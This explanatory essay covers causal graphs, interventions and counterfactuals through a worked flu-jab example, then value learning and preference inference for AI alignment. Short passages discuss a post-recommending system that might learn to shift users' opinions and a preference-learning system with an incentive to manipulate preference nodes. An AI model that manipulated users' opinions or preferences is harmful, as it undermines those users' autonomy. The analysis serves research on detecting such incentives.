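# Causal graph models of human decision making and what they can say about values

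## Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals for a single choice

A causal graph is a diagram in which each point stands for a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it began, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework in the 1980s, psychologists adopted it around 2000, and it entered economics in 2016.

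The same kind of graph can describe a person making a choice. Her choice depends on what she wants, what she believes, how much effort each option takes, and factors that no observer records, so a single choice is weak evidence of what she values. A graph that separated these influences and gave the size of each would, in principle, let an observer infer her values from her behaviour and predict what she would do if somebody corrected her beliefs. Nobody has such a graph for a whole person. The tools are easiest to learn on a case small enough to work out by hand.

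### A decision about a flu jab

A woman is deciding whether to have a flu jab. In this invented example, she believes her risk of catching flu this winter is 0.5 without the jab and 0.3 with it. Flu would lower her utility, a number for how much a person wants or dreads an outcome, by 10 units. The trip to get the jab and the sore arm would lower it by 1 unit. The expected benefit of the reduced risk is (0.5 − 0.3) × 10 = 2, so having the jab raises her expected utility by 2 − 1 = 1.

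If people always took the better option, she would have it for certain. Real choices are less regular, and economists usually allow for this with the logit choice rule, on which better options are chosen more often but not always. For two options that differ in utility by V, the probability of taking the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)).

With V = 1 this gives 73%. Each further unit of utility multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

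Kenneth Train's textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) traces the formula to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities themselves. Later work derived it instead by splitting the utility of each option into a part that the researcher can model and a part that the researcher cannot see and treats as random. The logit formula follows if the random parts have an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, and the economist Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that it follows only in that case. On this interpretation, the choice may seem random only because the observer lacks information, and the woman could know exactly why she stayed at home. The scale of utility is also defined only relative to the size of the random parts, so doubling every stake in the example while leaving the random parts unchanged raises the 73% to 88%.

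With two options, only the difference between the two random parts matters. Bierlaire's course slides *Binary choice* show that this difference follows the logistic distribution. The rule therefore becomes a threshold, which is the form a causal model needs. She has the jab whenever V is at least as large as a random draw from that distribution.

### The graph and its equations

The example has five variables. Information (I) is what she has read or heard about the vaccine, such as a leaflet. Belief (B) is the reduction in flu risk she expects from the vaccine, which is 0.2. Dislike of flu (D) is 10, inconvenience (K) is 1, and choice (C) is 1 if she has the jab and 0 if she does not.

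```
information ----> belief ----> choice
dislike of flu --------------> choice
inconvenience ---------------> choice

B = f(I, U_B)
C = 1 if B × D − K ≥ U_C, otherwise 0
```

U_B stands for everything besides information that shapes her belief. U_C stands for everything else that pulls her away from the jab on the day, such as rain or a bad mood, and has the logistic distribution. Information, dislike and inconvenience take their values from outside the model. A structural causal model consists of a graph, an equation for each variable and a distribution over the unmodelled influences. Oberst and Sontag's definition in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) also requires those influences to be independent of one another. We can leave the function f unspecified because none of the calculations below depends on it.

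Each equation is an assignment from right to left. Belief, dislike and inconvenience cause the choice, and rearranging the equation does not show that the choice causes the belief. The graph is an observer's account of what causes the woman's choice, and differs from her own picture of how vaccines and flu are connected.

Belief, dislike and inconvenience are the *parents* of choice, meaning its direct causes in this graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines a parent as a variable that, for some setting of all the other variables, changes the child when it is changed from outside. So belief is a parent of choice even though it would make no difference to a woman who did not mind flu at all (D = 0). Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the graph includes. If we add "worry about flu" between belief and choice, belief may no longer be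 a direct cause, even though nothing in the woman has changed.

Belief is a *mediator* between information and choice, because the leaflet affects what she does only through what she believes. Belief therefore *screens off* information from choice, which means that among women with the same belief, those who read the leaflet have the jab no more often than those who did not. An observer who could measure belief could check this. If leaflet readers still had the jab more often, the graph would be missing an arrow. For example, the leaflet might also reduce the inconvenience by giving the address of a walk-in clinic.

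A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate when neither affects the other, or makes a real effect look larger or smaller than it is. For example, an employer with an on-site clinic might hand out leaflets, which raises belief, and save its staff a trip, which lowers inconvenience. Belief and inconvenience would then be negatively correlated across women, although neither affects the other.

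Choice is a *common effect* of belief and inconvenience, so the two can be correlated among people who made the same choice even if they are independent in the whole population. Suppose half the women in a population believe the jab cuts their risk by 0.2 and half think it useless, and that, independently, inconvenience is 1 for half of them and 3 for the other half. Among the women who had the jab, 73% of those for whom it was easy are believers, compared with 85% of those for whom it was hard. The percentages differ because a woman who overcame a large inconvenience probably had a strong reason. A researcher who surveys people in the queue at the vaccination centre would find this pattern and might mistake it for a fact about how beliefs form.

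A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. Suppose the leaflet raises the believed benefit of the jab by 2 units of utility but, by listing side effects, also raises its expected unpleasantness by 2. Reading the leaflet would then be uncorrelated with having the jab, although it affects the choice along two paths. Methods that infer graphs from data usually assume that such exact cancellations do not occur. Beretta, in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), cites evidence that near-cancellations cause more trouble in samples of realistic size than researchers once thought.

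Even perfect data on correlations can't determine the direction of some arrows. For information, belief and choice, the graph above has the chain information → belief → choice. But women who already believe in the vaccine might seek out leaflets about it, so that belief causes both the reading and the choice. Or a woman might have the jab first, come to believe in it afterwards, and then read what agrees with her. All three graphs imply that the three variables correlate and that information and choice become independent once belief is held fixed. Graphs that imply the same independences in observed data are called *Markov equivalent*.

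In 1990, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unjoined variables meet. In the full flu-jab graph, the arrows from belief, dislike and inconvenience meet at choice, and those three variables are not joined to each other, so data on all of them would fix the direction from belief to choice. The arrow between information and belief could still point either way, unless we knew which came first. The direction matters a good deal to a health service, because handing out leaflets changes belief only if the arrow runs from information to belief.

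Causal graphs can represent feedback over time despite the ban on loops. A jab this year can affect what the woman believes next year. The usual way to model this, which Ambuehl and colleagues describe, is to give each year its own variables, so that the graph runs from this year's choice to next year's belief and then to next year's choice.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Information from one level cannot in general answer questions at a higher level.

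| Level | Question about the flu jab | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How often do women with her belief, dislike and inconvenience have the jab? | 73% |
| Intervention | How often would they have it if somebody made them believe it useless? | 27% |
| Counterfactual | This woman had the jab. Would she still have had it with that belief? | about 37% |

The first answer comes straight from the logit rule. The second requires an intervention that sets belief to zero from outside, written do(B = 0) in Pearl's notation. The intervention deletes the equation for belief, cuts the arrow from information to belief, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Net utility becomes 0 × 10 − 1 = −1, and the logit rule gives 27%.

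The difference between seeing and doing is clearest when the intervention is on the choice. In the earlier population, half the women believe in the jab. If inconvenience is 1 for everyone, only 27% of the women who decline the jab are believers, so learning that a woman declined is evidence about her belief. If the pharmacy instead runs out of vaccine, nobody has the jab, and half the women still believe in it. The shortage cuts the arrows into choice, so we can no longer infer anything about its usual causes from the choice.

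Observing a woman's belief and setting it give different results when a confounder affects both belief and choice. Suppose half of a group of women work where there is an on-site clinic. Of these, 80% believe the flu jab cuts their risk by 0.2 and the rest think it useless. Among the women without a clinic, the shares are reversed. Inconvenience is 1 with a clinic and 3 without one, and everyone dislikes flu equally. An observer will find that 64% of believers and 9% of disbelievers have the jab, a gap of 55 points. If someone could set every woman's belief, 50% would have the jab if all were made believers and 16% if all were made disbelievers, a gap of 34 points. The other 21 points arise because believers are more likely to work where there is a clinic, which makes the jab more convenient.

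The observer can recover the smaller figure without an experiment. She works out how often believers have the jab with a clinic (73%) and without one (27%), then averages the two using the shares of clinic and non-clinic women in the whole group, half and half, instead of their shares among believers. Pearl writes this as the sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z), where z is the confounder. The result is correct only if the clinic is the sole common cause, and Pearl points out that when the graph joins all three variables, no data on them could refute that assumption. Randomisation avoids the problem by breaking the actual causal links into the variable being studied. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of the American draft lottery, which Joshua Angrist used in 1990 to measure the effect of military service, since chance rather than social background decided who served.

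The counterfactual question is about one woman on one occasion, and what she actually did is evidence about her. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the answer by a procedure with three steps, traditionally called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction: use what happened to narrow down the noise. She had the jab, so the pull against it on the day, U_C, was at most 1.
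2. Action: carry out the intervention. Set belief to 0, which lowers net utility to −1.
3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the narrowed noise. She would still have had the jab only if U_C was at most −1. The chance of that, given that it was at most 1, is 0.269 / 0.731, or 37% (exactly 1/e).

Of a hundred women like her, about 27 would have the jab whatever they believed about it, 46 would have it only if they thought it worked, and 27 would not have it either way. An observer who has seen this woman in the clinic knows that she is one of the 73 in the first two groups, so the probability that she would have had the jab even if she had thought it didn't work is 27 in 73, or 37%. This is higher than the 27% for intervention because women who turn up are, on average, more favourable to the jab for reasons outside the model.

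The picture of the hundred women relies on an assumption called monotonicity, which here means that no woman would have the jab *only* if she thought it useless. The percentages don't require this. The 27 who have the jab when they think it useless could equally be the 27 who refuse it when they think it works. Every observation and experiment would come out the same, but the answer to the counterfactual question would be zero. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the limits that data place on such answers. With the flu-jab numbers and no confounding, their formula allows anything from 0 to 37%, and under monotonicity the answer is 37%. The counterfactual is therefore not *identifiable* from the data alone, meaning that several answers fit the data and we need an assumption to choose among them.

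Such women are hard to imagine, so monotonicity seems reasonable here, but it can't be tested, as Oberst and Sontag say of monotonicity in general. Reversals are fairly common in medicine, and Beretta gives a toy model of a drug that helps nine out of ten patients and harms the other one.

More options leave more room for models with the same probabilities to give different counterfactual answers. Oberst and Sontag take four possible outcomes with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, which an intervention changes to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. They ask what would have happened under the intervention in a case where the second outcome occurred. Two models that agree on all eight probabilities give different answers, one the third outcome and the other the fourth. The third is an odd answer, since the intervention made that outcome less likely and left the second as likely as before. Oberst and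 Sontag propose a condition that excludes it, and show that a model with one Gumbel draw per option satisfies the condition. The logit rule follows from the same noise, so a logit model of choice comes with a natural, though optional, way to answer counterfactuals. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, compared ways of carrying the noise over from the actual case to the imagined one. They found that the wrong one raised the error of counterfactual estimates three- to ninefold, although it appeared to fit the data equally well, and that more data did not reduce the error.

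### From choices back to values

So far, choices were derived from given utilities, whereas inferring values means working back from choices to utilities. Suppose an observer knows what women believe but not what they care about, and finds that 73% of those who expect a risk cut of 0.2 have the jab, compared with 27% of those who expect none. Taking the logarithm of the odds inverts the logit rule, giving 0.2 × D − K = 1 for the first group and −K = −1 for the second. Inconvenience (K) is therefore 1 and dislike of flu (D) is 10. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys the general method, in which the researcher describes each option by numerical features, gives each feature an unknown weight, and searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

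Computer scientists who want machines to serve people's interests face a similar task. *Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour, their statements or other evidence, instead of having a programmer write it down. This is useful because most of what people care about is hard to state completely in advance. A system that arranged the woman's medical appointments, for instance, would need to estimate how she weighs a sore arm against a week in bed.

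*Inverse reinforcement learning* is one technique for this. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method usually deals with sequences of actions, such as a driver's route through a city, and it always needs an assumption about how the person plans. In the flu-jab example, the logit rule and the known beliefs serve as this assumption. Without the beliefs, we couldn't calculate how much the woman dislikes flu, because another woman who expects a risk cut of 0.4 and dislikes flu by only 5 units would choose exactly as she does.

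### Why correlations are not enough

A program that only had to guess who will have the jab this winter would not need a causal model. It could rely on correlations in last winter's records, as long as this winter resembled the last. Those correlations can mislead when something changes. In the group with the on-site clinic, a predictor fitted to past choices would learn that 64% of believers have the jab. A health authority that used it to plan a campaign, and then convinced every woman, would expect 64% to have the jab but get 50%, because the campaign would change beliefs without opening any clinics. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot generally predict this from past sales, because other circumstances may also have been different when the price was high.

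A causal model works better because an intervention or a change of circumstances usually alters one or two of its equations and leaves the others unchanged. If the clinic closes, the inconvenience changes, but belief, dislike and inconvenience can still combine into a choice in the same way. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) that any agent, human or artificial, must have learned a causal model of the relevant variables, at least implicitly, if it generalises well across a family of such changes.

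McFadden ran a real test of this kind on a utility-based model of choice in the 1970s, when the San Francisco area was building a new rail system, BART. In the magazine *Access* (2002), McFadden recalls wanting an "acid test" of whether such models could forecast demand for a form of transport that did not yet exist. The team surveyed commuters before the trains ran and interviewed the same people again in 1975. *Access* reports that the model predicted 6.3% would travel to work by BART and 6.2% did, while the official forecast was about 15%. Some of that precision was luck, since the same model put solo drivers at 55.8% when the true share was 59.9%. But because there were no past train journeys to extrapolate from, the forecast had to come from how commuters weighed the features of the journeys they already made, and it could succeed only if those weights stayed the same when the trains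 arrived.

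## Deciding what the graph is a model of

The graph of the flu-jab decision was a *choice-process model*, a causal graph that an observer draws of what makes a person choose as she does. The woman deciding also has a *subjective causal model*, the causal graph that she believes in and uses to predict what her actions will do. In hers, the jab makes flu less likely and flu means a week in bed. The two kinds of graph look alike, and a researcher who confuses them can badly misjudge what she values.

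### Her graph and the observer's

```
Subjective causal model: what she believes

jab ----> flu ----> week in bed
jab ----> sore arm

Choice-process model: why she chooses

information ----> belief ----> jab ----> flu
dislike of flu --------------> jab
inconvenience ---------------> jab
```

In her own graph nothing causes the jab. She treats it as something she can set either way, and works out what would follow. In the observer's graph the jab is the thing to explain, so most of the arrows point into it. (It is the earlier variable "choice", with one more arrow for what happens afterwards.)

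Both graphs have an arrow from jab to flu, but it means something different in each. In her graph, it means that she believes the vaccine changes her risk, which she could believe even if the vaccine were useless. Asking her might show whether the arrow belongs there, but a clinical trial can't. In the observer's graph, the arrow is a claim about viruses and immune systems, which a trial could refute.

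Removing the arrow also has different results in the two graphs. If the clinic secretly replaces the vaccine with salt water, the arrow disappears from the observer's graph, but the decision maker still believes the vaccine works and gets it with a probability of 73%. If somebody convinces her that the vaccine is useless, the arrow disappears from her own graph and the probability falls to 27%, although the vaccine works as well as before.

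The observer's graph represents the woman's whole subjective model with the single variable "belief", whose value, 0.2, is the strength of the arrow from jab to flu in her model. Suppose the vaccine lowers her risk by only 0.05, and a researcher assumes that she knows this. The researcher sees that women like her have the jab 73% of the time, which under the logit rule means a net utility of 1. With inconvenience at 1, the researcher solves 0.05 × D − 1 = 1 and concludes that she dislikes flu by 40 units, four times the true figure. The researcher would also expect a leaflet with the correct number to change nothing, when it would lower her probability of having the jab to 38%.

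Mistaken subjective models can explain a good deal of behaviour. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The firm's belief that advertising causes sales, drawn as an arrow in the graph, helps to explain why it advertises, whether or not the adverts work. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) formalises this with a decision maker who has a fixed causal graph, uses it to interpret past data, and favours the actions that look best as a result.

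An observer can know a person's causal graph without knowing how she reasons with it. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Rehder asked people to assume that three variables formed a causal chain. Even when he told them the value of the middle variable, they judged the final effect more likely if the first cause was present. In a chain, the first cause should make no difference once the middle variable is known. So an observer who copies a person's graph correctly, but assumes she calculates correctly with it, may predict the wrong choice.

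### Influence diagrams

In the early 1980s, Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams, which are graphs designed to represent decisions. Besides ordinary variables, called chance nodes, an influence diagram has decision nodes and utility nodes. A decision node represents a choice, and a utility node gives the number the decision maker wants to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that she knows the variable's value when she chooses.

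*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the other arrows represent causes. The decision node has no equation until the decision maker supplies one by choosing a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each thing she might observe.

Suppose the woman will know, before she decides, whether there is a flu outbreak at her workplace. She thinks an outbreak happens there in half of all winters.

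```
outbreak ----> [jab] ----> flu ----> (utility)
outbreak ----------------> flu
               [jab] --------------> (utility)
```

| | Flu risk without jab | Flu risk with jab | Net gain from jab | Probability of jab under the logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 × 10 − 1 = 2.2 | 90% |
| No outbreak | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 × 10 − 1 = −0.2 | 45% |

Averaged over winters, the risks are 0.5 and 0.3, as in the original example. Her best policy is to have the jab only if there is an outbreak. Its expected utility is −3.9, compared with −4 for having the jab every winter, so knowing whether there is an outbreak is worth 0.1 units to her.

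Once she has a policy, the decision node has an equation like any other variable. Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model. The arrow from outbreak to jab, which represented something she knows, now represents a cause of what she does. An influence diagram therefore connects the two kinds of graph, because we can use it to turn her beliefs and utilities into a model of how she chooses.

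An observer can use an influence diagram to forecast other people's decisions. In *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013), American analysts want to predict a decision by Iraq. They draw an influence diagram of Iraq's decision, solve it, and use the solution as their own probabilities for what Iraq will do. The method assumes that the decision maker acts rationally.

Gal and Pfeffer (2014) drop that assumption in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* by representing a person's best strategy separately from what she actually does. In their invented baseball example, a manager whose team is leading tells a runner to steal a base 75% of the time, although she would do so 20% of the time if both teams played their best strategies. For the flu jab, the probabilities are 100% and 0% under the best policy, and 90% and 45% under the logit rule. Gal and Pfeffer's method beat the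 top entries from a rock-paper-scissors competition for computer programs, which is some evidence that it can model unknown opponents, but not that it can model human ones.

A diagram can also leave out an assumption that its conclusion depends on. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies an example in earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on a system that recommends posts to a user. The system is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. In the diagram, this reward does not depend on how the posts change the user's opinions, so the system seemed to have no incentive to change them. But designers commonly fit such a model to records of past clicks. In that case, a change in how people react to posts would change the model, then the reward, and then what the system learns to recommend. The same diagram also fits a system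 whose user model is built in some other way, and that system could still have no incentive to change the user's opinions.

### A causal test of agency

Drawing a decision node assumes that something in the system is making a decision. Kenton and colleagues propose a test for this, based on defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

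Their simplest example is a mouse on ice that can choose to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, choosing left would get the cheese more often. The mouse passes the test if it switches to left once it has had time to learn this.

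To draw this, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a *mechanism*, which controls how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for its decision is its policy. An arrow from the slipperiness to the policy means that the mouse changes its policy when the slipperiness changes.

Similar experiments can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from either side and then changes the ice. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a way to the cheese. Similarly, suppose flu no longer put anybody in bed. If news about how well the jab prevents flu would then not affect the woman, she minds flu only because of the week in bed.

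Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure recovers the correct diagram from experiments on every mechanism. The assumption that fits people worst is that the agent maximises expected utility in every situation the experimenter creates. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph leaves out the week in bed, the procedure will label flu as something she values for its own sake.

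Kenton and colleagues say that the method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. They ran no experiment on people, and they also say that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

The woman in the example passes with respect to flu, because hearing that the vaccine is useless makes her much less likely to have the jab. A colleague might have the jab every October because a nurse comes to her desk, regardless of what she hears about the vaccine. The colleague fails with respect to flu, but she might still respond to a different consequence, such as what the nurse would think of her. An observer who leaves that consequence out of the graph could mistake her choice for a habit.

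People also adapt by degrees. If the believed effect of the vaccine fell from 0.2 to 0.15, a perfect maximiser would still get vaccinated, because the vaccine would still be worth having. Under the logit rule, the woman's probability of getting vaccinated drops from 73% to 62%. Her inconsistency breaks the assumption behind the proof but makes small adaptations easier to detect.

The test also qualifies one of the main attractions of causal models, that a change in one part of the world usually leaves the other equations alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent's policy is an exception, because it responds to changes elsewhere. In a graph without the variable "belief", the equation for the jab would have to change every time the vaccine improved and the woman heard about it. If the graph includes belief, the new information changes her belief, and the equation that turns beliefs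 into choices can stay the same. This is a practical reason to put a person's subjective model inside the choice-process model.

### Where values go

Researchers have put values in different places in these models. One way to compare these placements is to ask what it would mean to intervene on the values in each model.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. In the flu-jab graph, dislike of flu is such a cause. Setting it to 0 lowers the woman's probability of having the jab from 73% to 27%, and setting it to 20 raises it to 95%.

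Rain on the day also causes her choice, but rain isn't one of her values, so the definition relies heavily on the correction by reflection. Irving and Askell describe the corrected answer as the one a person would give if she knew everything relevant, had unlimited time to think and could avoid her biases. In a causal graph, part of the correction would be to set her belief about how much the vaccine cuts her risk to the true value. If the true value is 0.05, the corrected woman usually stays at home, although the actual woman usually has the jab.

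But reflection could also change how much she dislikes flu, and then the answer would depend on how she reflected. Irving and Askell acknowledge that it is unclear whether reflection has a well-defined end point for real people. They cite Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell.

In practice, nobody knows how to change her dislike of flu without changing anything else. A friend's stay in hospital might make her both dread flu more and think it more likely. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and how to set it. Dislike of flu does not yet meet that standard, so no known experiment could directly check the calculated 95%.

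In an influence diagram, values are utilities attached to outcomes. A utility node comes after the choice and has no arrows out of it, so the utility she gets in January can't affect what she did in October. But the utility *function*, the rule that scores outcomes such as a week in bed, can affect her choice. In Kenton and colleagues' graphs, this function is a mechanism with an arrow to the agent's policy. Intervening on it means changing how much the outcomes matter to her before she settles on a policy, so values are causes here too.

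Utilities can also summarize a person's preferences without any claim about what goes on in her head. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts from a person's preferences between interventions. It proves that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function under which she prefers one intervention to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Changing the utility function then means describing somebody with different preferences, and we can't tell from the summary what in her would have to change for her to have them.

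Some writers on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want, have argued that preferences come after choices. On this view, some process in a person generates her decisions, and her preferences are statistical patterns in those decisions. To say that she prefers having the jab is to say that she has it in most winters. The pattern can be used to predict her next choice but doesn't cause it, just as animals make decisions without knowing what they prefer. If this is right, researchers should study the process that generates decisions. One suggestion is that its main input is valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience.

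Nobody can intervene on such a pattern separately from the choices that make it up. Changing the fact that she has had the jab in seven of the last ten winters means changing what she did in at least one of them. Kenton and colleagues also require that no value of one variable rule out a value of another, and ten jabs in ten winters rules out a rate of seven in ten. The pattern therefore can't be a variable alongside the choices. The account allows one exception. She may notice the pattern, think of herself as someone who gets vaccinated, and act on that. Her belief about the pattern is then the cause, and a falsified medical record could change it.

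Readers objected that this account still has an arrow where there shouldn't be one. When a computer plays a game, the movement of charge in its circuits and the game are the same event described at two levels, so the charge does not cause the game in the way a leaflet causes a belief. If decision processes and values are related like this, values come neither before nor after decisions. The account's proponent largely accepted the point. Another critic doubted that studying the underlying process would make values easier to learn, since people are much easier to model than the evolution that produced them.

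*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) similarly links causal graphs and influence diagrams to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system physically and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. Causal graphs can represent the first kind of explanation, and influence diagrams can represent the second. Kenton and colleagues' procedures translate between these two descriptions of a single system, but neither graph represents the translation as an arrow.

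If values belong to a higher level of description, an intervention on them has to work by changing something at a lower level, and usually many different changes would do. The woman might come to dislike flu more because she was badly ill last winter, or because she nursed somebody who was. If every change that raised her dislike to 20 also raised her probability of having the jab to 95%, an observer could safely treat dislike as an ordinary cause. If the effect depended on which change occurred, the graph would need finer variables. So the objection about levels does not rule out a variable for values in a choice-process model, but before trusting one, researchers need to check that different ways of changing it have the same effect.

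### The proposal to learn a causal model of preferences

In two grant proposals, PabloAMC, a physicist then finishing a doctorate in quantum computing, explicitly planned to have machines learn human preferences as part of a causal model. The first, *A FLI postdoctoral grant application*, dates from November 2021 and was for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Because preferences are not directly observable, it suggests that designers might give the system an initial graph that includes a node for them, and the system would then refine the graph. PabloAMC hoped that such a system would cope better with new environments, be easier for people to inspect and need less human feedback.

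The application also lists several difficulties. Passive observation does not generally reveal causal structure, so the system would need to choose informative interventions. The nodes it learned would have no labels, so somebody would have to work out what they meant. Preferences might also be spread over several nodes, which would make it hard to ensure that the system had no incentive to manipulate one of them. PabloAMC called the document a collection of "half-baked research ideas", and nobody commented on it.

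The second proposal, *An Open Philanthropy grant proposal*, went to a different funder and focused on methods that learn the variables themselves from raw data. It mainly aimed to separate what people care about from what merely correlates with it, because a system that optimizes hard for a correlate may break the correlation. One suggested experiment would use causal methods to repeat earlier work in which programs learned Atari games from human feedback, then test how well the results carried over to modified games. The funder accepted the proposal, but PabloAMC postponed the research position.

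One commenter replied that the proposal's central term was too vague and advised reading the older literature on causal inference, which the commenter said machine-learning researchers often reinvent badly. The commenter's main objection was that many problems look causal but aren't. On this view, a problem is causal when the distribution we want to know about is larger than the one we have data on. Ordinary prediction doesn't qualify, and neither does standard reinforcement learning, because it involves no confounding. The commenter added that no method can predict the effects of something on which there are no data.

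PabloAMC agreed with the last point and explained that the aim was to transfer causal knowledge from situations with experimental data to new ones. In response to the main objection, PabloAMC said that value learning might be causal after all, because human preferences are unobserved and can act as confounders.

This answer is right only for some graphs. In the original flu-jab graph, dislike of flu affects only the choice, so leaving it unmeasured makes individual women's choices harder to predict but doesn't distort the estimated effect of a leaflet. The estimate can be distorted if dislike of flu also affects who reads the leaflets. Suppose half the women dislike flu by 10 units and half don't mind it, and the leaflets have no effect. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second read leaflets, 64% of readers and 36% of non-readers will have the jab. An observer who can't see the dislike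 might attribute the whole 28-point difference to the leaflets.

Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, develop the idea for language models. Developers commonly train these models using a second model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, that scores how good an answer is. They identify users' objectives as a source of confounding in these comparisons. For example, a user's objective could affect both what she asks and which answer she prefers, so the scoring model might learn a link between topics and good answers that would not hold for other users. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar recommend targeted interventions when collecting the comparisons, because observational data alone have inherent limits.

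## Choosing the variables and asking people for the arrows

The flu-jab graph has five variables because five were enough for the arithmetic. To model a real person, a researcher has to choose the variables before anyone can say which arrows join them, and collecting more data on badly chosen variables won't fix the choice.

### What makes a usable variable

Each variable has to be something that could change while the others stay the same. The woman's risk of flu without the jab (0.5), her risk with it (0.3) and the difference between them (0.2) can't all go into one graph, because any two of them fix the third. They are related by subtraction, and an arrow would wrongly present that relation as causal.

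How finely the variables are divided also matters. "Inconvenience" has so far covered both the trip to the clinic and the sore arm. Suppose each accounts for half of it, and the woman takes soreness as a sign that the vaccine is working. A nurse who comes to her home removes the trip, which cuts inconvenience from 1 to 0.5 and raises her probability of having the jab from 73% to 82%. A painless patch cuts inconvenience by the same amount, but without the soreness she trusts the vaccine less. If the risk reduction she expects falls from 0.2 to 0.15, her probability stays at 73%. The effect of cutting inconvenience to 0.5 therefore depends on which half is removed, so the observer should split the variable in two. If the woman didn't take soreness as a sign that the vaccine was working, one variable would be enough.

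A variable should also mean the same thing to the person as to the observer. Many people call any feverish cold "flu". If the woman does, she may say that she is very likely to get flu and that it isn't so bad, and both answers will mislead an observer who takes "flu" to mean influenza and a week in bed. Ambuehl and colleagues list a wider version of this problem among the open questions. They ask whether people think of "the economy" as one variable or think of unemployment, GDP and share prices separately. An economist who asks how unemployment affects GDP may be asking about two parts of what the respondent treats as a single variable.

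Each added variable also multiplies the possible graphs. Any two variables can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or none. Three variables make three pairs, so there are 27 possible diagrams. Two of these are loops, which leaves 25 causal graphs. Four variables allow 543 graphs, and five, as in the flu-jab example, allow 29,281. Algorithms can search among these graphs using data on the listed variables. Economists have also worked out when a person's choices alone would reveal her graph, but the most direct method is to ask her.

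### Numbers, words and drawings

Researchers have asked people to express their causal beliefs in numbers, words or drawings. Ambuehl and colleagues find that each method has a different weakness.

With numbers, the respondent states probabilities, such as how likely she would be to catch flu with the jab and without it. This assumes the least about her, since her answers needn't fit any graph. But the questions multiply quickly, and a question about every possible effect may draw her attention to effects she had never considered. A complete account of how a yes-or-no variable depends on four causes, each with three possible values, needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 probabilities. (Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, use this example and print 27, but their own formula gives 81.)

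Rahul and Chowdhury avoid the burden by putting the questions to a language model. The language model plays a panel of invented characters, and Rahul and Chowdhury fill in the probabilities by averaging the characters' answers after leaving out the extremes. As an example, they model people's intention to consult an Ayurvedic doctor, using eight variables and 99 probabilities. In the resulting model, social norms matter much more than people's confidence in their own abilities. Rahul and Chowdhury present the method as a cheap first pass that can't replace data from people. Until someone compares the result with such data, it describes only the simulated panel.

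People normally describe causes in words, which somebody then has to turn into arrows. Ambuehl and colleagues report a 2024 study by Andre and others, who asked people, "Which factors do you think caused the increase in the inflation rate?" Two research assistants then coded the answers as graphs. When one assistant drew an arrow between two factors, the other drew it too 77% of the time. Their graphs were identical 51% of the time. The easy cases are those where every factor points directly at inflation. When one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time.

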